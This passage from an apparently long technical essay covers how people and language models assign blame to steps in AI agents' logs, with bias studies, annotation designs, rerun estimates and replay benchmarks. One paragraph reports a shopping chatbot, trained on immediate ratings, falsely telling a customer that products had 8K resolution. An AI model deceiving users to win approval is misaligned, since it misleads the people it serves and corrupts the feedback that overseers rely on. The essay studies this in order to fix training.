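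|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3 | Odd but harmless command | Yes | No | −0.50 | At most 0.10 |
| Steps 4–5 | Sending the report | No | Yes | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Steps 1–5 | Sending the report | Yes | Yes | −0.70 | At most 0.90 |

If the developer cuts the sequence after step 3, the odd command comes last in the first segment, so recency and abnormality both draw the judge's attention to it. She doesn't know the result, so it can't influence her. If she sees only steps 4 and 5, she learns that the report was wrong but not that the agent had opened the wrong table. She may then blame these two steps for the 0.50 that the agent lost before the segment began.

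Suppose the developer asks which is better, steps 1–3 or steps 4–5. Steps 4–5 did less harm if harm is measured by the agent's own chance of success, but much more if it is measured by regret. After the wrong query, an agent that made the best decisions would have checked the date and still succeeded 90% of the time, so the query lowered the best achievable chance of success by at most 0.10. Going on without a check lowered it by 0.80. A judge who prefers steps 1–3 may be reacting to the failed report at the end of steps 4–5, or she may be applying the regret standard correctly.

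Regret can also justify blaming a late step. If the agent could still have checked the date after computing the total, skipping the check at step 4 was still recoverable, and the whole 0.80 belongs to sending the report unchecked at step 5. Regret falls on the last point where good decisions could have saved the task, even if this particular agent would almost never have made them.

Developers can choose where to cut a log instead of cutting after a fixed number of steps. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided logs from coding agents into about 152,000 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending with the action in which the agent declares the work finished. This keeps a request together with the agent's response to it, but a mistake the agent made on an earlier request can still lie outside the segment.

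A language model labeled each segment for problems such as insufficient testing. Its input included the user's next message, if there was one, but not whether the project accepted the code. That message could be a complaint or a request to undo the work, so it can reveal part of the result.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the code written in a segment survived into the final version. This measure also has a hindsight problem, because later segments can overwrite earlier work. If a user changes her mind and the agent rewrites a correct function, the original segment gets a low score for work that was right at the time.

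### Longer segments and noisier credit

A longer segment is more likely to include both a mistake and its consequences, but it also gives the judge more to weigh in a single choice. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) discuss this tradeoff in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, where they use comparisons to correct a human-written reward function. In three of their four test tasks, the comparisons covered complete attempts of 100 to 300 steps. They suspect their results were noisy because it is difficult to assign credit over such long attempts.

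They did not compare long and short segments to test this, and a program made the choices instead of people. They used complete attempts because calculating regret was not feasible for their more realistic tasks, and because choices by partial return on short segments would not have resembled human judgments. Regret and partial return agree on complete attempts that start and end in the same situations, as long as chance plays no part.

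Good steps could be harder to identify by comparing longer attempts. Suppose one attempt contains a step that is better than its counterpart in the other by 0.10, and the value of every other step varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. If each attempt has five steps, the one with the better step will be better overall about 96% of the time. With 145 steps each, the median length in LongRCA Bench, this falls to about 62%. Even a perfect judge would then often choose the attempt without the better step, and the program would need many more choices to identify the step as good.

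The coding data offer some indirect support. All the segments that contribute to a set of changes share one result, which is whether the project accepts the changes, while code survival gives each segment its own score. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on code survival was better at telling successful segments from unsuccessful ones than a model trained on acceptance, even though fewer segments had a survival label (4% against 6%). The two labels also measure different things, so length may not explain the difference.

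### Peaks and endings

Someone judging a longer segment also has to combine many moments into one impression. People often rate a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Fredrickson and Kahneman proposed this peak-end rule in 1993. *From Experience to Memory* describes their study, in which participants used a slider to show how they felt while watching short film clips and then rated each clip as a whole. The most extreme and final moments together best predicted the overall ratings.

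*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 estimates and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's overall rating of it (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66). The beginning had a weaker effect, and the length had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and end did, so the high correlation does not mean that people ignore everything else, especially since a good experience tends to have a good peak and a good end.

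The rule is also less reliable outside the laboratory. Scharbert et al. (2025) cite studies that found an effect of only the peak or only the end, and others that found neither after accounting for the average. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* notes that the classic demonstrations used intense experiences, such as pain, and that the evidence from calmer ones is weaker. When people rated a whole day, their average feeling predicted the rating best and the end hardly mattered. Reading an agent's log is usually closer in intensity to an ordinary day than to a painful medical procedure.

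An annotator also judges someone else's performance rather than her own experience. In *Evaluating Dynamic Performance*, Reb and Cropanzano (2007) asked 64 business students to rate imaginary salespeople's past performance from −100 to 100, based on 26 weeks of sales figures. The average ratings below are for groups of salespeople with the same average sales.

| Pattern of sales | Average rating |
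|---|---|
| Improving | 25 |
| Falling, then recovering | 12 |
| Steady | 2 |
| Rising, then falling | −1 |
| Deteriorating | −17 |

Whether sales rose or fell over the weeks made a difference of 42 points between salespeople who had sold the same amount. Average sales mattered more, with a difference of about 112 points between the highest and lowest groups. The experiment varied the whole trend, so it does not isolate the effect of the last week. But if judges treat agents the same way, they may prefer an agent that gets into trouble and recovers over one that works steadily, even when both do equally well overall.

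It is reasonable to give some weight to the ending when judging an agent's segment. The last step of an unfinished segment determines the position from which the agent must continue, whereas a salesperson's last week adds no more to past sales than the first. The regret model takes this position into account. A judge makes a mistake if she counts it again as evidence of how good the earlier decisions were.

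Judges of other people can also give more weight to the beginning. In *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability* (Smith, 2009), ultimate frisbee players watched clips of another player and rated that player's ability. When they gave a single rating at the end, they rated the player higher if the successful clips came first. The effect disappeared when they gave a rating after each step, but an unrelated task halfway through the clips produced a recency effect. Being asked about ability may explain part of the contrast with the salespeople, since early successes can create an impression of ability that later failures do not fully undo. An annotator might therefore favor a strong start when asked how capable an agent is, and a strong finish when asked how well it did.

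Later performance can change how people rate an earlier segment. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, 183 people watched an average lecture followed by two good or two poor ones. Those who rated the lectures after a delay gave the average lecture a higher rating if good lectures had followed it. An annotator who reads a whole trajectory before rating its segments could make the same mistake, though she can reread the log instead of relying on memory.

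## Changing what the judge sees and is asked

Developers can try to prevent outcome bias by hiding an attempt's result from the judge, and recency effects by hiding the steps after the one being judged. They can also leave the log as it is and change the question they ask the judge. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from medicine, forensic science and simple games, so applying it to agents' logs takes some guesswork.

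### Hiding the result

Doctors who review a colleague's case, like people who label failed agents, read a record of someone else's decisions, usually knowing that it ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 cases that had gone wrong. Each case had a second version that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

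All these reviewers knew that something had gone wrong, so the study cannot show what they would have said without knowing. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) varied what doctors knew about the outcome. They gave 191 Dutch doctors four cases, each randomly assigned a bad ending, a good ending or no ending. The table shows how many doctors rated the care adequate in three of the cases.

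| Case | Quality of care, by design | Bad ending | No ending | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the ending made no significant difference. For abdominal pain, nearly all of the effect came from the bad ending, which made the care look worse. For chest pain, almost everyone already thought the care was inadequate, and the larger change came from the good ending, which made the care look better. A developer who hides only the failures would leave this leniency in place, and the same leniency keeps the wrong query in the lucky refund report from being blamed.

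Some of the ending's influence may be reasonable learning about how risky each case was. A sensible estimate of the risk before the ending is known should roughly equal the average of the estimates after each ending, weighted by how likely each ending is. For the chest pain patient, doctors put the chance of a bad result at 49% when they saw no ending, 62% after a bad one and 38% after a good one. The weighted average is 0.49 × 62 + 0.51 × 38 = 50%, so these doctors may have learned exactly as much as they should. For abdominal pain, the estimates were 15% with no ending, 32% after a bad one and 20% after a good one. The weighted average is 22%, well above 15%. Estimates rose even after a good ending, which is no reason to think a case was riskier, so error probably explains part of the rise, although chance may also explain some of it.

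Telling judges to ignore the result would be easier than hiding it, but such instructions have often failed. *Bias is persistent* cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies (8,474 participants) in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it.

The result is hard to hide in an agent's log because the last message may state it, and an error or a user's complaint may reveal it earlier. A stricter design shows the judge one step at a time and asks for a label before revealing the next. This adds no reading, and it should weaken the recency effect because every step is the latest one when the judge rates it. But the judge also can't see a step's later effects before rating it. A command may look harmless until the agent tries to open a file ten steps later and finds that the command deleted it.

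### When the judge needs the result

Sometimes the judge cannot tell what a step did until its consequences appear. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper cannot. If she rates the conversation straight away, her rating depends on what she expects from the product, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by lying. A model trained on immediate feedback told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it when neither did.

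Their method uses a language model to simulate what the shopper would do next and what the result would be. The judge sees these consequences before comparing two conversations. During training, another language model stood in for the human judge. The researchers then tested two of the resulting chatbots with 200 people, about half of them using each one.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after consequences |
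|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally well at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one was worse. The study is weaker evidence about human annotators, because a language model gave all the training feedback. A person who saw the same consequences might have overreacted to them.

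These findings fit with the medical ones because the two kinds of study differ in what the result adds. The shopper learned whether the product had the feature she needed, which was already settled while the chatbot was talking and didn't depend on luck. In the bypass story, participants already knew the odds, and chance decided whether the patient lived.

We can work out where the line falls for a judge who is estimating the chance of success after a step. Let m be her average estimate before she knows the result, and v the variance of her beliefs. A careful judge's estimates after a success and after a failure should differ by k = v / [m(1 − m)], the same gap as in the bath story. Let b be the gap that the actual judge shows. If her beliefs were well calibrated to begin with, her average squared error is:

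result hidden: v

result shown: v + m(1 − m) × b(b − 2k)

Showing the result therefore helps if b is less than 2k. If b is the reasonable reaction k plus a bias c, showing the result helps when c is less than k. The replication of the bypass study suggests that c is roughly 0.23.

| What the judge can see | Reasonable reaction k | Better design if c = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows which year the refunds table covers | 0 | Hide the result |
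| The log omits the year, and the agent picks the wrong table one time in ten | 0.17 | Hide, by a small margin |
| The log omits the year, and the agent picks the wrong table half the time | 0.32 | Show the result |
| A shopper has no idea whether a product has the feature | 1 | Show the result |

The developer can also show the judge the part of the result that was already true when the agent acted, and hide the part that depended on chance afterwards. For the twin refund reports, the judge would learn that the table covered last year but not whether the two years' figures coincided. The twins would then look the same to her, and she would still catch the wrong query. But someone has to find these facts for every attempt, including the apparent successes.

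### Rating first and seeing the result afterwards

Forensic examiners face a similar problem, because information they need can also mislead them. Some laboratories use linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyzes the fingerprint from the crime scene and records her conclusions and her confidence in them before she sees the suspect's print. She can more easily justify changing a conclusion that she marked as tentative than one she was sure of. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order partly because investigators had found circular reasoning behind its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield.

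For an agent's log, the procedure could look like this:

1. The judge reads the log without the result, labels each step and records her confidence.
2. The software saves these labels and shows her the result.
3. She may change a label only if she points to something in the log that she missed or misread.
4. The developer keeps both versions and trains on the first unless the change has a valid reason.

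The last rule matters because an early rating does not seem to stop the ending from influencing a later one. When Kneer and Skoczeń asked people to rate the probability of harm before they learned the ending, the ending still influenced their judgments of blame. Scholars recommend ordering information this way in forensic psychology, but *Bias is persistent* notes a lack of research on whether it works there.

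A study of medical training is relevant to whether the judge should see the result. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, asked 62 supervisors to score trainee doctors in six invented cases. In every case the trainee overlooked a second possible diagnosis, such as a blood clot in the lung of a patient who seemed to have pneumonia. The patient recovered in one version and got worse in the other. Supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient got worse. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average score was a pass in the first version and a fail in the second.

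The supervisors also made more criticisms after a bad ending (2.35 per case, versus 1.80). The trainee had made the same mistake in both versions, so some of this criticism was probably deserved, and the trainees whose patients recovered should have heard it too. Van Sassen and colleagues argue against always withholding the ending in daily practice, partly because knowing it prompts useful comments, and they suggest separating the comments from the score. The two-stage form applies the same idea to agents by letting the judge use the result to find mistakes but not to decide how much they count.

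The form can introduce a new bias if the judge searches harder for mistakes after a failure than after a success. In the refund example, 100 of every 1,000 attempts use the wrong table, and 30 of these succeed by luck or because the agent recovers. If the judge misses the wrong table on her first reading and looks again only after failures, those 30 queries keep a good label. Having her recheck a random sample of successes would show how often this happens.

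### Stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues used a simpler method to keep later mistakes from drawing blame away from earlier ones. Their labelers stopped at the first incorrect step in each math solution. This saves time, and a dramatic mistake near the end can't distract from an earlier one that the labeler has already found. The rule doesn't address outcome bias, because the labelers could see the correct answer while they worked.

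The first-error rule also suits math better than agents. In a calculation, most of what follows a wrong line contains the same error, but an agent keeps receiving new information and can recover. Suppose the refund agent opens last year's table at step 2, checks the date at step 4 and corrects its query. The check has an advantage of +0.60, the largest in the example, but the rule gives it no label, so the agent learns nothing from it. The rule also leaves new harm after the first error unlabeled, as when an agent leaks a customer's data and later deletes the account.

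Newer datasets treat the later steps in different ways. The error-propagation rule of Fan and colleagues covers every step, so the date check could receive a +1. The rule in LongRCA Bench excludes repaired errors, which accounts for recovery but still leaves all the other steps unlabeled.

A compromise would be to label only the first error, later mistakes that do not depend on it, and later steps where the agent had a real chance to notice it. In the refund report, this would add the missing date check at step 4 but not the routine message at step 5. Chances to notice the first error are common, since most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced contained evidence against it.

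### Asking narrower questions

Developers could also ask about wrongness, causation, lost chance and blame on separate scales. A judge troubled by the harm can then express this in her blame rating without changing her wrongness rating. In the story of the child left by the bath, the drowning affected punishment ratings much more than wrongness ratings, so asking about wrongness should reduce the influence of the result, but not remove it. Separate scales should also help with the abnormality effect, since a judge can call an odd command improper without calling it the cause of the failure. However, judges would have to give more ratings, and even three scales would require 48 for a sixteen-step conversation.

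Another question to ask the judge is what a competent agent would have done with the information it had at that step. This targets hindsight bias and corresponds to capacity in the path model of blame. Asking the question may do little on its own. The students Fischhoff tested overestimated what they would have known even when he asked them to answer as if they had not learned the result. The question should work better if the software hides everything after the step, because the judge then has no knowledge of later events to set aside.

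The most direct way to measure lost chance is to ask the judge for the chance of success before and after each step. The chance after step 2 must equal the chance before step 3, and so on, which limits how much blame she can put on the last step. If she thinks the refund agent had a 0.10 chance of success before it sent the report, sending it cannot have lowered that chance by more than 0.10.

Hindsight distorts both estimates, but subtracting one from the other cancels part of the distortion. Suppose that knowing about the failure lowers every estimate by a fifth. The wrong query then seems to lower the chance of success by 0.40 instead of 0.50, and the missing check by 0.16 instead of 0.20, so their relative sizes stay the same. Fischhoff's results fit a different pattern, in which people who know the result give it roughly twice the odds. The estimates of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10 then become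 0.67, 0.18 and 0.05. The drop from the wrong query barely changes, at 0.49, while the drop from the missing check shrinks by more than a third, to 0.12. In this example, hindsight would shift blame toward the earlier mistake, which is the opposite of the recency effect.

The estimates may be poor. An annotator who has read only a few logs does not know how often the agent recovers from a wrong query unless the developer tells her its usual success rate.

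### Teaching judges what to compare

Judges can also learn a rule for comparing segments. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the rule that a training program assumes. They used the delivery game from the earlier research on partial return and regret. Participants learned what every move was worth and then chose between pairs of segments, each up to three moves long. The researchers tried three interventions:

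- Showing the quantity: each segment's partial return or regret appeared on the screen, with no instruction to use it.
- Training: participants learned to calculate the quantity and practiced on twelve pairs with feedback.
- Changing the question: instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw a question that hinted at one of the rules.

Two follow-up experiments tested whether training carried over to a new spaceship game and whether the question mattered more in a game that involved chance. The table shows how often people chose the segment that the target rule ranked higher.

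| Intervention | Target rule | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
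| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changing the question, with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| Changing the question, with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |

Showing people the quantity had large effects for both rules, but the software can calculate it only if the developer already knows the true rewards, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this experiment as a proof of concept. Training worked for both rules in the original game. However, the trained groups also saw a question that named the quantity they had learned, for example by asking which path had the highest "score so far", so the training may not explain the whole effect.

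Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the reason. On seven-point scales, people trained in regret found it harder to focus than people trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and felt less able to work out the quantity they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0). Yet they agreed with their rule more often (6.6 against 4.8), so their difficulty was in calculating regret rather than accepting it as a rule.

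The results for wording are the most useful for step labels, because wording is so easy to change. Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" moved choices toward partial return by about ten points, while asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. Many developers would try the decision-making question to reduce outcome bias. The game with chance was the fairest test of it, because tunnels sent the van to random places and a good decision could turn out badly. In that game, agreement with regret was slightly lower with the question than without it, though the difference was not significant.

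The last rule in the table, change in expected return, equals the luck in a segment minus the regret from its decisions. To encourage people to use this rule, the researchers asked them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question didn't significantly affect agreement with the rule, but it made people's choices fit regret better on a measure that allows for inconsistent choices. A developer should therefore test a new wording on cases with known answers instead of trusting what it seems to mean.

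In most comparisons, the program also learned better rewards from the influenced choices. The clearest exception was training in partial return, where the data lacked some pairs the program needs under that rule. Adding 50 artificial pairs of this kind improved the results.

Sessions with training took about 30 minutes and sessions without it about 15, judging by the payments, which aimed at $15 an hour. The researchers excluded many participants who misunderstood the game or were not paying attention, including 19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. They removed nine of 19 people from the untrained group but only one of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. Outside the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual people could have noticeably changed the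 percentages.

### Imagining alternatives at every step

To counter recency and abnormality effects, a form could ask, for every step, what else the agent might have done and whether the task would then have succeeded. The judge would have to consider the early and ordinary steps she would normally take for granted.

The experiments by Henne and colleagues suggest that such prompts can work, since telling people which event to imagine happening differently changed the size of the order effect. They also suggest that a prompt about only one step could create its own bias. In the earlier example of the counterfactual effect size model, the early and late errors were both necessary for the failure but got strengths of 0.26 and 0.94. If the judge imagines each error missing half the time, both get 0.58. Equal attention removes the effect of position, but it does not help her determine which error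 lowered the chance of success more.

A related technique is to have people consider the opposite of what they believe. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with 192 people who answered hard questions with help from GPT-4. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. Those were only a quarter of the total, so even a useful correction there would have had a small effect on the average.

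Before a judge marks a step as the cause of a failure, she could write the best case for calling it reasonable. That should help most when her first impression is wrong. However, participants in the experiment chose between two answers rather than dividing blame among many steps. Writing a case for each of 145 steps would also take far too long, so the developer could ask only about the steps the judge has already marked and a few picked at random from each part of the log. These would be mixed together so that she cannot tell whether the next prompt will concern a step she marked.

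### Holding judges to account for their reasoning

Developers can also change what judges expect to answer for. Under outcome accountability, a judge answers for whether her labels match something, such as the final result, while under process accountability she answers for how she reached them. Paying annotators for marking steps that predict failure would hold them accountable for outcomes and encourage them to let the result guide their labels. Under process accountability, a reviewer would instead check whether each label cites evidence that was available at that step.

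The study of medical supervisors gives a reason not to expect too much from process accountability. About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's process and hardly any mentioned the result, yet the result still moved their scores by a full point. When they scored the trainees again after writing the comments, the gap was unchanged. Nobody had told them they would have to defend their scores, so the study does not test process accountability directly. But it does show that a judge can justify a score entirely in terms of process when the score depends partly on luck. A reviewer who knows the result would probably find that justification convincing, so the reviewer should not see the result either.

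Asking for specific evidence is at least practical with agents' logs. In *AutoLibra*, Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025) had people comment on the behavior of web agents, game-playing agents and others. Annotators had to name particular good or bad behaviors and avoid general praise, such as saying the agent was good at its task. They needed less than five minutes per trajectory. A language model then linked each comment to the part of the log it concerned, and human checkers rated 95% of a sample of these links as fully correct. The annotators commented after reading the whole trajectory, so recency and outcome effects could still have influenced what they mentioned, and the experiment did not measure either effect.

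### Matching designs to tendencies

| Design | Main target | Main cost | Basis for using it on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the result | Outcome bias, hindsight bias | Misses errors the log does not reveal | Extrapolated from medical reviews |
| Hide later steps | Recency effect, hindsight bias | Hides what a step led to | Extrapolated |
| Show consequences | Misleading claims by the agent | Lets in luck | Tested on advice chatbots, with an AI judge |
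| Rate first, then show the result | Outcome bias, hindsight bias | A second pass through the log | Extrapolated from forensic practice |
| Stop at the first error | Recency effect | Ignores recovery and later harm | In use for math solutions; effect on bias unmeasured |
| Use separate scales | Outcome bias, abnormality effect | Several ratings per step | Extrapolated from stories about people |
| Ask what a competent agent would have done | Hindsight bias | Weak unless later steps are hidden | Extrapolated |
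| Ask for the chance before and after | Recency effect, abnormality effect | Needs knowledge of the agent's habits | Extrapolated |
| Reword the question | Outcome bias | Unpredictable effects | Tested on short segments of a grid game |
| Train judges in a rule | Outcome bias | About twice the time, and fatigue | Tested on short segments of a grid game |
| Imagine alternatives at every step | Recency effect, abnormality effect | Too slow for long logs | Extrapolated |
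| Process accountability | Outcome bias | Needs reviewers who do not know the result | Extrapolated; citing specific behavior is practical on agents' logs |

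## Replacing or correcting the human verdict

A developer who distrusts people's step labels can rerun the agent and count its successes, ask a language model to find the mistake, or keep the human labels and correct them statistically. Reruns are attractive because counting successes gives no extra weight to a step for coming last or looking odd. But they measure how much a step lowered the chance of success, or whether it caused the failure, so a developer learns little from them about whether the step was wrong or blameworthy.

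### Finishing the task many times from one point

The direct way to estimate value, the chance of success from a given point, is to let the agent continue from there many times. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, describe the usual procedure for math, called Monte Carlo estimation. A language model finishes a partial solution N times, and if M of the answers are correct, the estimated chance of success from that point is M/N.

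Suppose a developer reruns the refund agent 20 times from each point, with new refund figures each time. The table also shows a cruder label that some developers use, which counts a step as correct if at least one of eight reruns succeeds.

| Restart after | Average successes in 20 | Estimated value | Change | Chance that at least one of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: opens the ticket | 16 | 0.80 | 0 | Over 99% |
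| Step 2: queries the wrong table | 6 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 94% |
| Step 3: runs the odd command | 6 | 0.30 | 0 | 94% |
| Step 4: skips the date check | 2 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 57% |
| Step 5: sends the report | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 57% |

On average, the changes match the advantages. The odd command and the final step get no blame, so neither the abnormality effect nor the recency effect can affect the estimates. But 20 reruns from each point give only a rough estimate. The change at step 4 has a standard error of about 0.12, and the developer would need about 750 reruns from each point to reduce it to 0.02.

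Reruns can also repeat an attempt's luck. If the software restores the same database each time, the two years' figures match in every rerun or in none. In reruns that start just after step 2, the agent would succeed 22.5% of the time in the twin with the wrong report and 97.5% of the time in the lucky twin, although it made the same mistake in both. Drawing new figures for each rerun brings both estimates back to 30%. A developer who wants to remove the effect of luck must therefore vary the facts the agent could not have known between reruns.

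Running a 145-step log 20 times from every point would take 2,900 reruns. Sun and colleagues reduce this number by looking only for the first wrong step. They estimate the chance of success near the middle, discard the half that can't contain the first error, and repeat. This takes about eight estimates for 145 steps, but it assumes that the chance of success stays low after a mistake. If the agent recovers, the search can move to the wrong half.

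### Two errors in rerun labels

Developers often use these estimates to label steps as correct or incorrect, which causes two kinds of error. A wrong step can score well because the agent later recovers. In the refund example, the wrong query passes the "at least one success" test 94% of the time. A correct step can also score badly because of later mistakes. If an agent opens the right table but has only a 5% chance of finishing the rest of the task, there is a 66% chance that all eight reruns fail and the correct query gets a negative label.

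*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from models trained on such labels. One solution included the false claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37), and the model scored that step 88.9 out of 100. In another, the model scored a correct conversion from base 3 at only 40.3.

They also compared rerun labels with human labels on math steps, using seven language models to finish the solutions. The labels agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, and F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. Larger models did no better than small ones. These figures are poor. In the full set of human labels, about 73% of steps are marked correct. If the test steps have a similar share, marking every step correct would match the human labels more often than the rerun labels did, although it would find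 no errors.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing judgments of whether a step is correct with estimates of the chance of success after it. Xie and colleagues hold that a step's correctness should not depend on who finishes the solution, but its effect on the chance of success does. The refund agent still has a 30% chance of success after the wrong query, so 0.30 is a good estimate of the step's value, even though it would be false to label the step "correct".

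There are partial remedies. Xie and colleagues used a language model to discard successful solutions that openly corrected the step in question, which raised agreement with people to 67–71%. Sun and colleagues divide the chance of success after a step by the chance at the start, and call the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. The wrong query gets 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, so the rule correctly marks it as wrong. But the rule also marks every step after the first error as wrong, including the harmless command at step 3.

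### Changing one step and replaying the rest

Monte Carlo estimates show how far a step lowered the chance of success, but not what would have prevented the failure. Counterfactual replay reruns an attempt with one step changed to test whether that change would have prevented it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method to test 13 language models on 62 failures from a simulated online store, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and similar work.

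Each model read a failed attempt, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The software restored the store to its state before that step and carried out the new action, and the original agent continued alone, five times. For comparison, the software also replayed the agent's original action at the same step five times:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

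Grok 4.7 scored highest. Its replacements led to success 55.8% of the time, a gain of 51.3 percentage points over the original actions. The lowest-scoring model had a gain of 32.3 points. With only 62 failures, none of the differences between models was statistically reliable after adjustment for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired, and some of these may have needed more than one correction.

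The control rerun matters because agents often succeed on a second try. When the software picked a step at random and replayed the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the control, changing nothing would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The control also has to start from the same step as the correction. In one failure, nine models rewrote the email the agent had sent at step 43, and four or five of each model's five continuations succeeded, compared with one in the control. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five of its continuations failed, while three succeeded with the original refund.

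Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, used reruns to test a language model's guesses about where teams of agents had gone wrong. Their software edited the plan or an instruction at the suspected step and ran the rest three times. On tasks from Who&When, the dataset of failed research attempts, 17.6% of these reruns succeeded. The figure was 27.5% on easier research questions and 49.0% on math problems. Ma and colleagues did not subtract the success rate of unedited reruns, so some of these repairs may be due to luck. The share is hard to estimate, because the rate that Canale and Soulis cite for unguided reruns, only 6.9%, comes from another dataset.

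A failed repair doesn't prove that the suspected step was correct either. In the Who&When tasks, about 60% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the new instruction. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added one, editing the instructions could solve the task.

### The best place to repair a failure

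An error can be repaired at a later step than the one where it began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount would prevent the failure. Both repairs count under their score, but only the one at step 5 would count under a label for where the error began.

The same thing happens in the refund report. Suppose the software restores the failed attempt exactly, including the figures that do not coincide.

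| Replacement | Success with the new action | Success with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: query the right table | 86% | 22.5% | +63 points |
| Step 4: check the date | 90% | 0% | +90 points |

The error began at step 2, which lowered the chance of success more than step 4 did, but step 4 is the better place for a repair. Causal repair compares the agent's action with a good alternative, while advantage compares it with what the agent usually does. This agent usually skips the date check, so skipping it again gets only a small penalty under advantage. Causal repair is useful for rescuing failed attempts, but a developer who wants to know where errors begin still needs a different label.

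### Restoring the same situation

Replay also depends on restoring the agent's original situation. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code, unchanged, from 71 failed attempts in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. Their strict check required the printed output, the database changes and the test results to match the original. With the original settings, 42 attempts passed this check, and 68 passed when the software also reset the random-number generator before each interaction.

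Most of this gap came from harmless differences in text about expiring login tokens. When the researchers compared only the database changes and test results, the totals were 66 and 70.

A more worrying case passed every check under both procedures. Liu and Lu then added the same request for a password-reset code to both restored versions, and it produced different database entries because the random-number generators were in different states. They also added a short program that logged out and then reused an earlier login, which one version accepted and the other refused. So two replays can look identical up to the repair and still respond differently to what comes next. Liu and Lu did not test repairs, so we don't know how often this changes a verdict about which step was to blame.

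Canale and Soulis avoided much of this problem by building a store that always gives the same replies to the same actions, and by checking that every reply matched before they changed anything. Doing this is much harder with live websites and real customers, so most real failures will still need a judge who works from the log.

### Asking a language model to find the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When and tested whether GPT-4o could find the steps that people had labeled. They tried three ways of reading a log:

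- Whole log: the model reads everything and names a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops when it sees a mistake.
- Halving: the model chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half.

The table shows how often the model named the labeled step, with and without access to the right answer to the research question. The fixed team's logs were much longer than those of the teams assembled for each question.

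| Method | New teams, answer shown | New teams, answer hidden | Fixed team, answer shown | Fixed team, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

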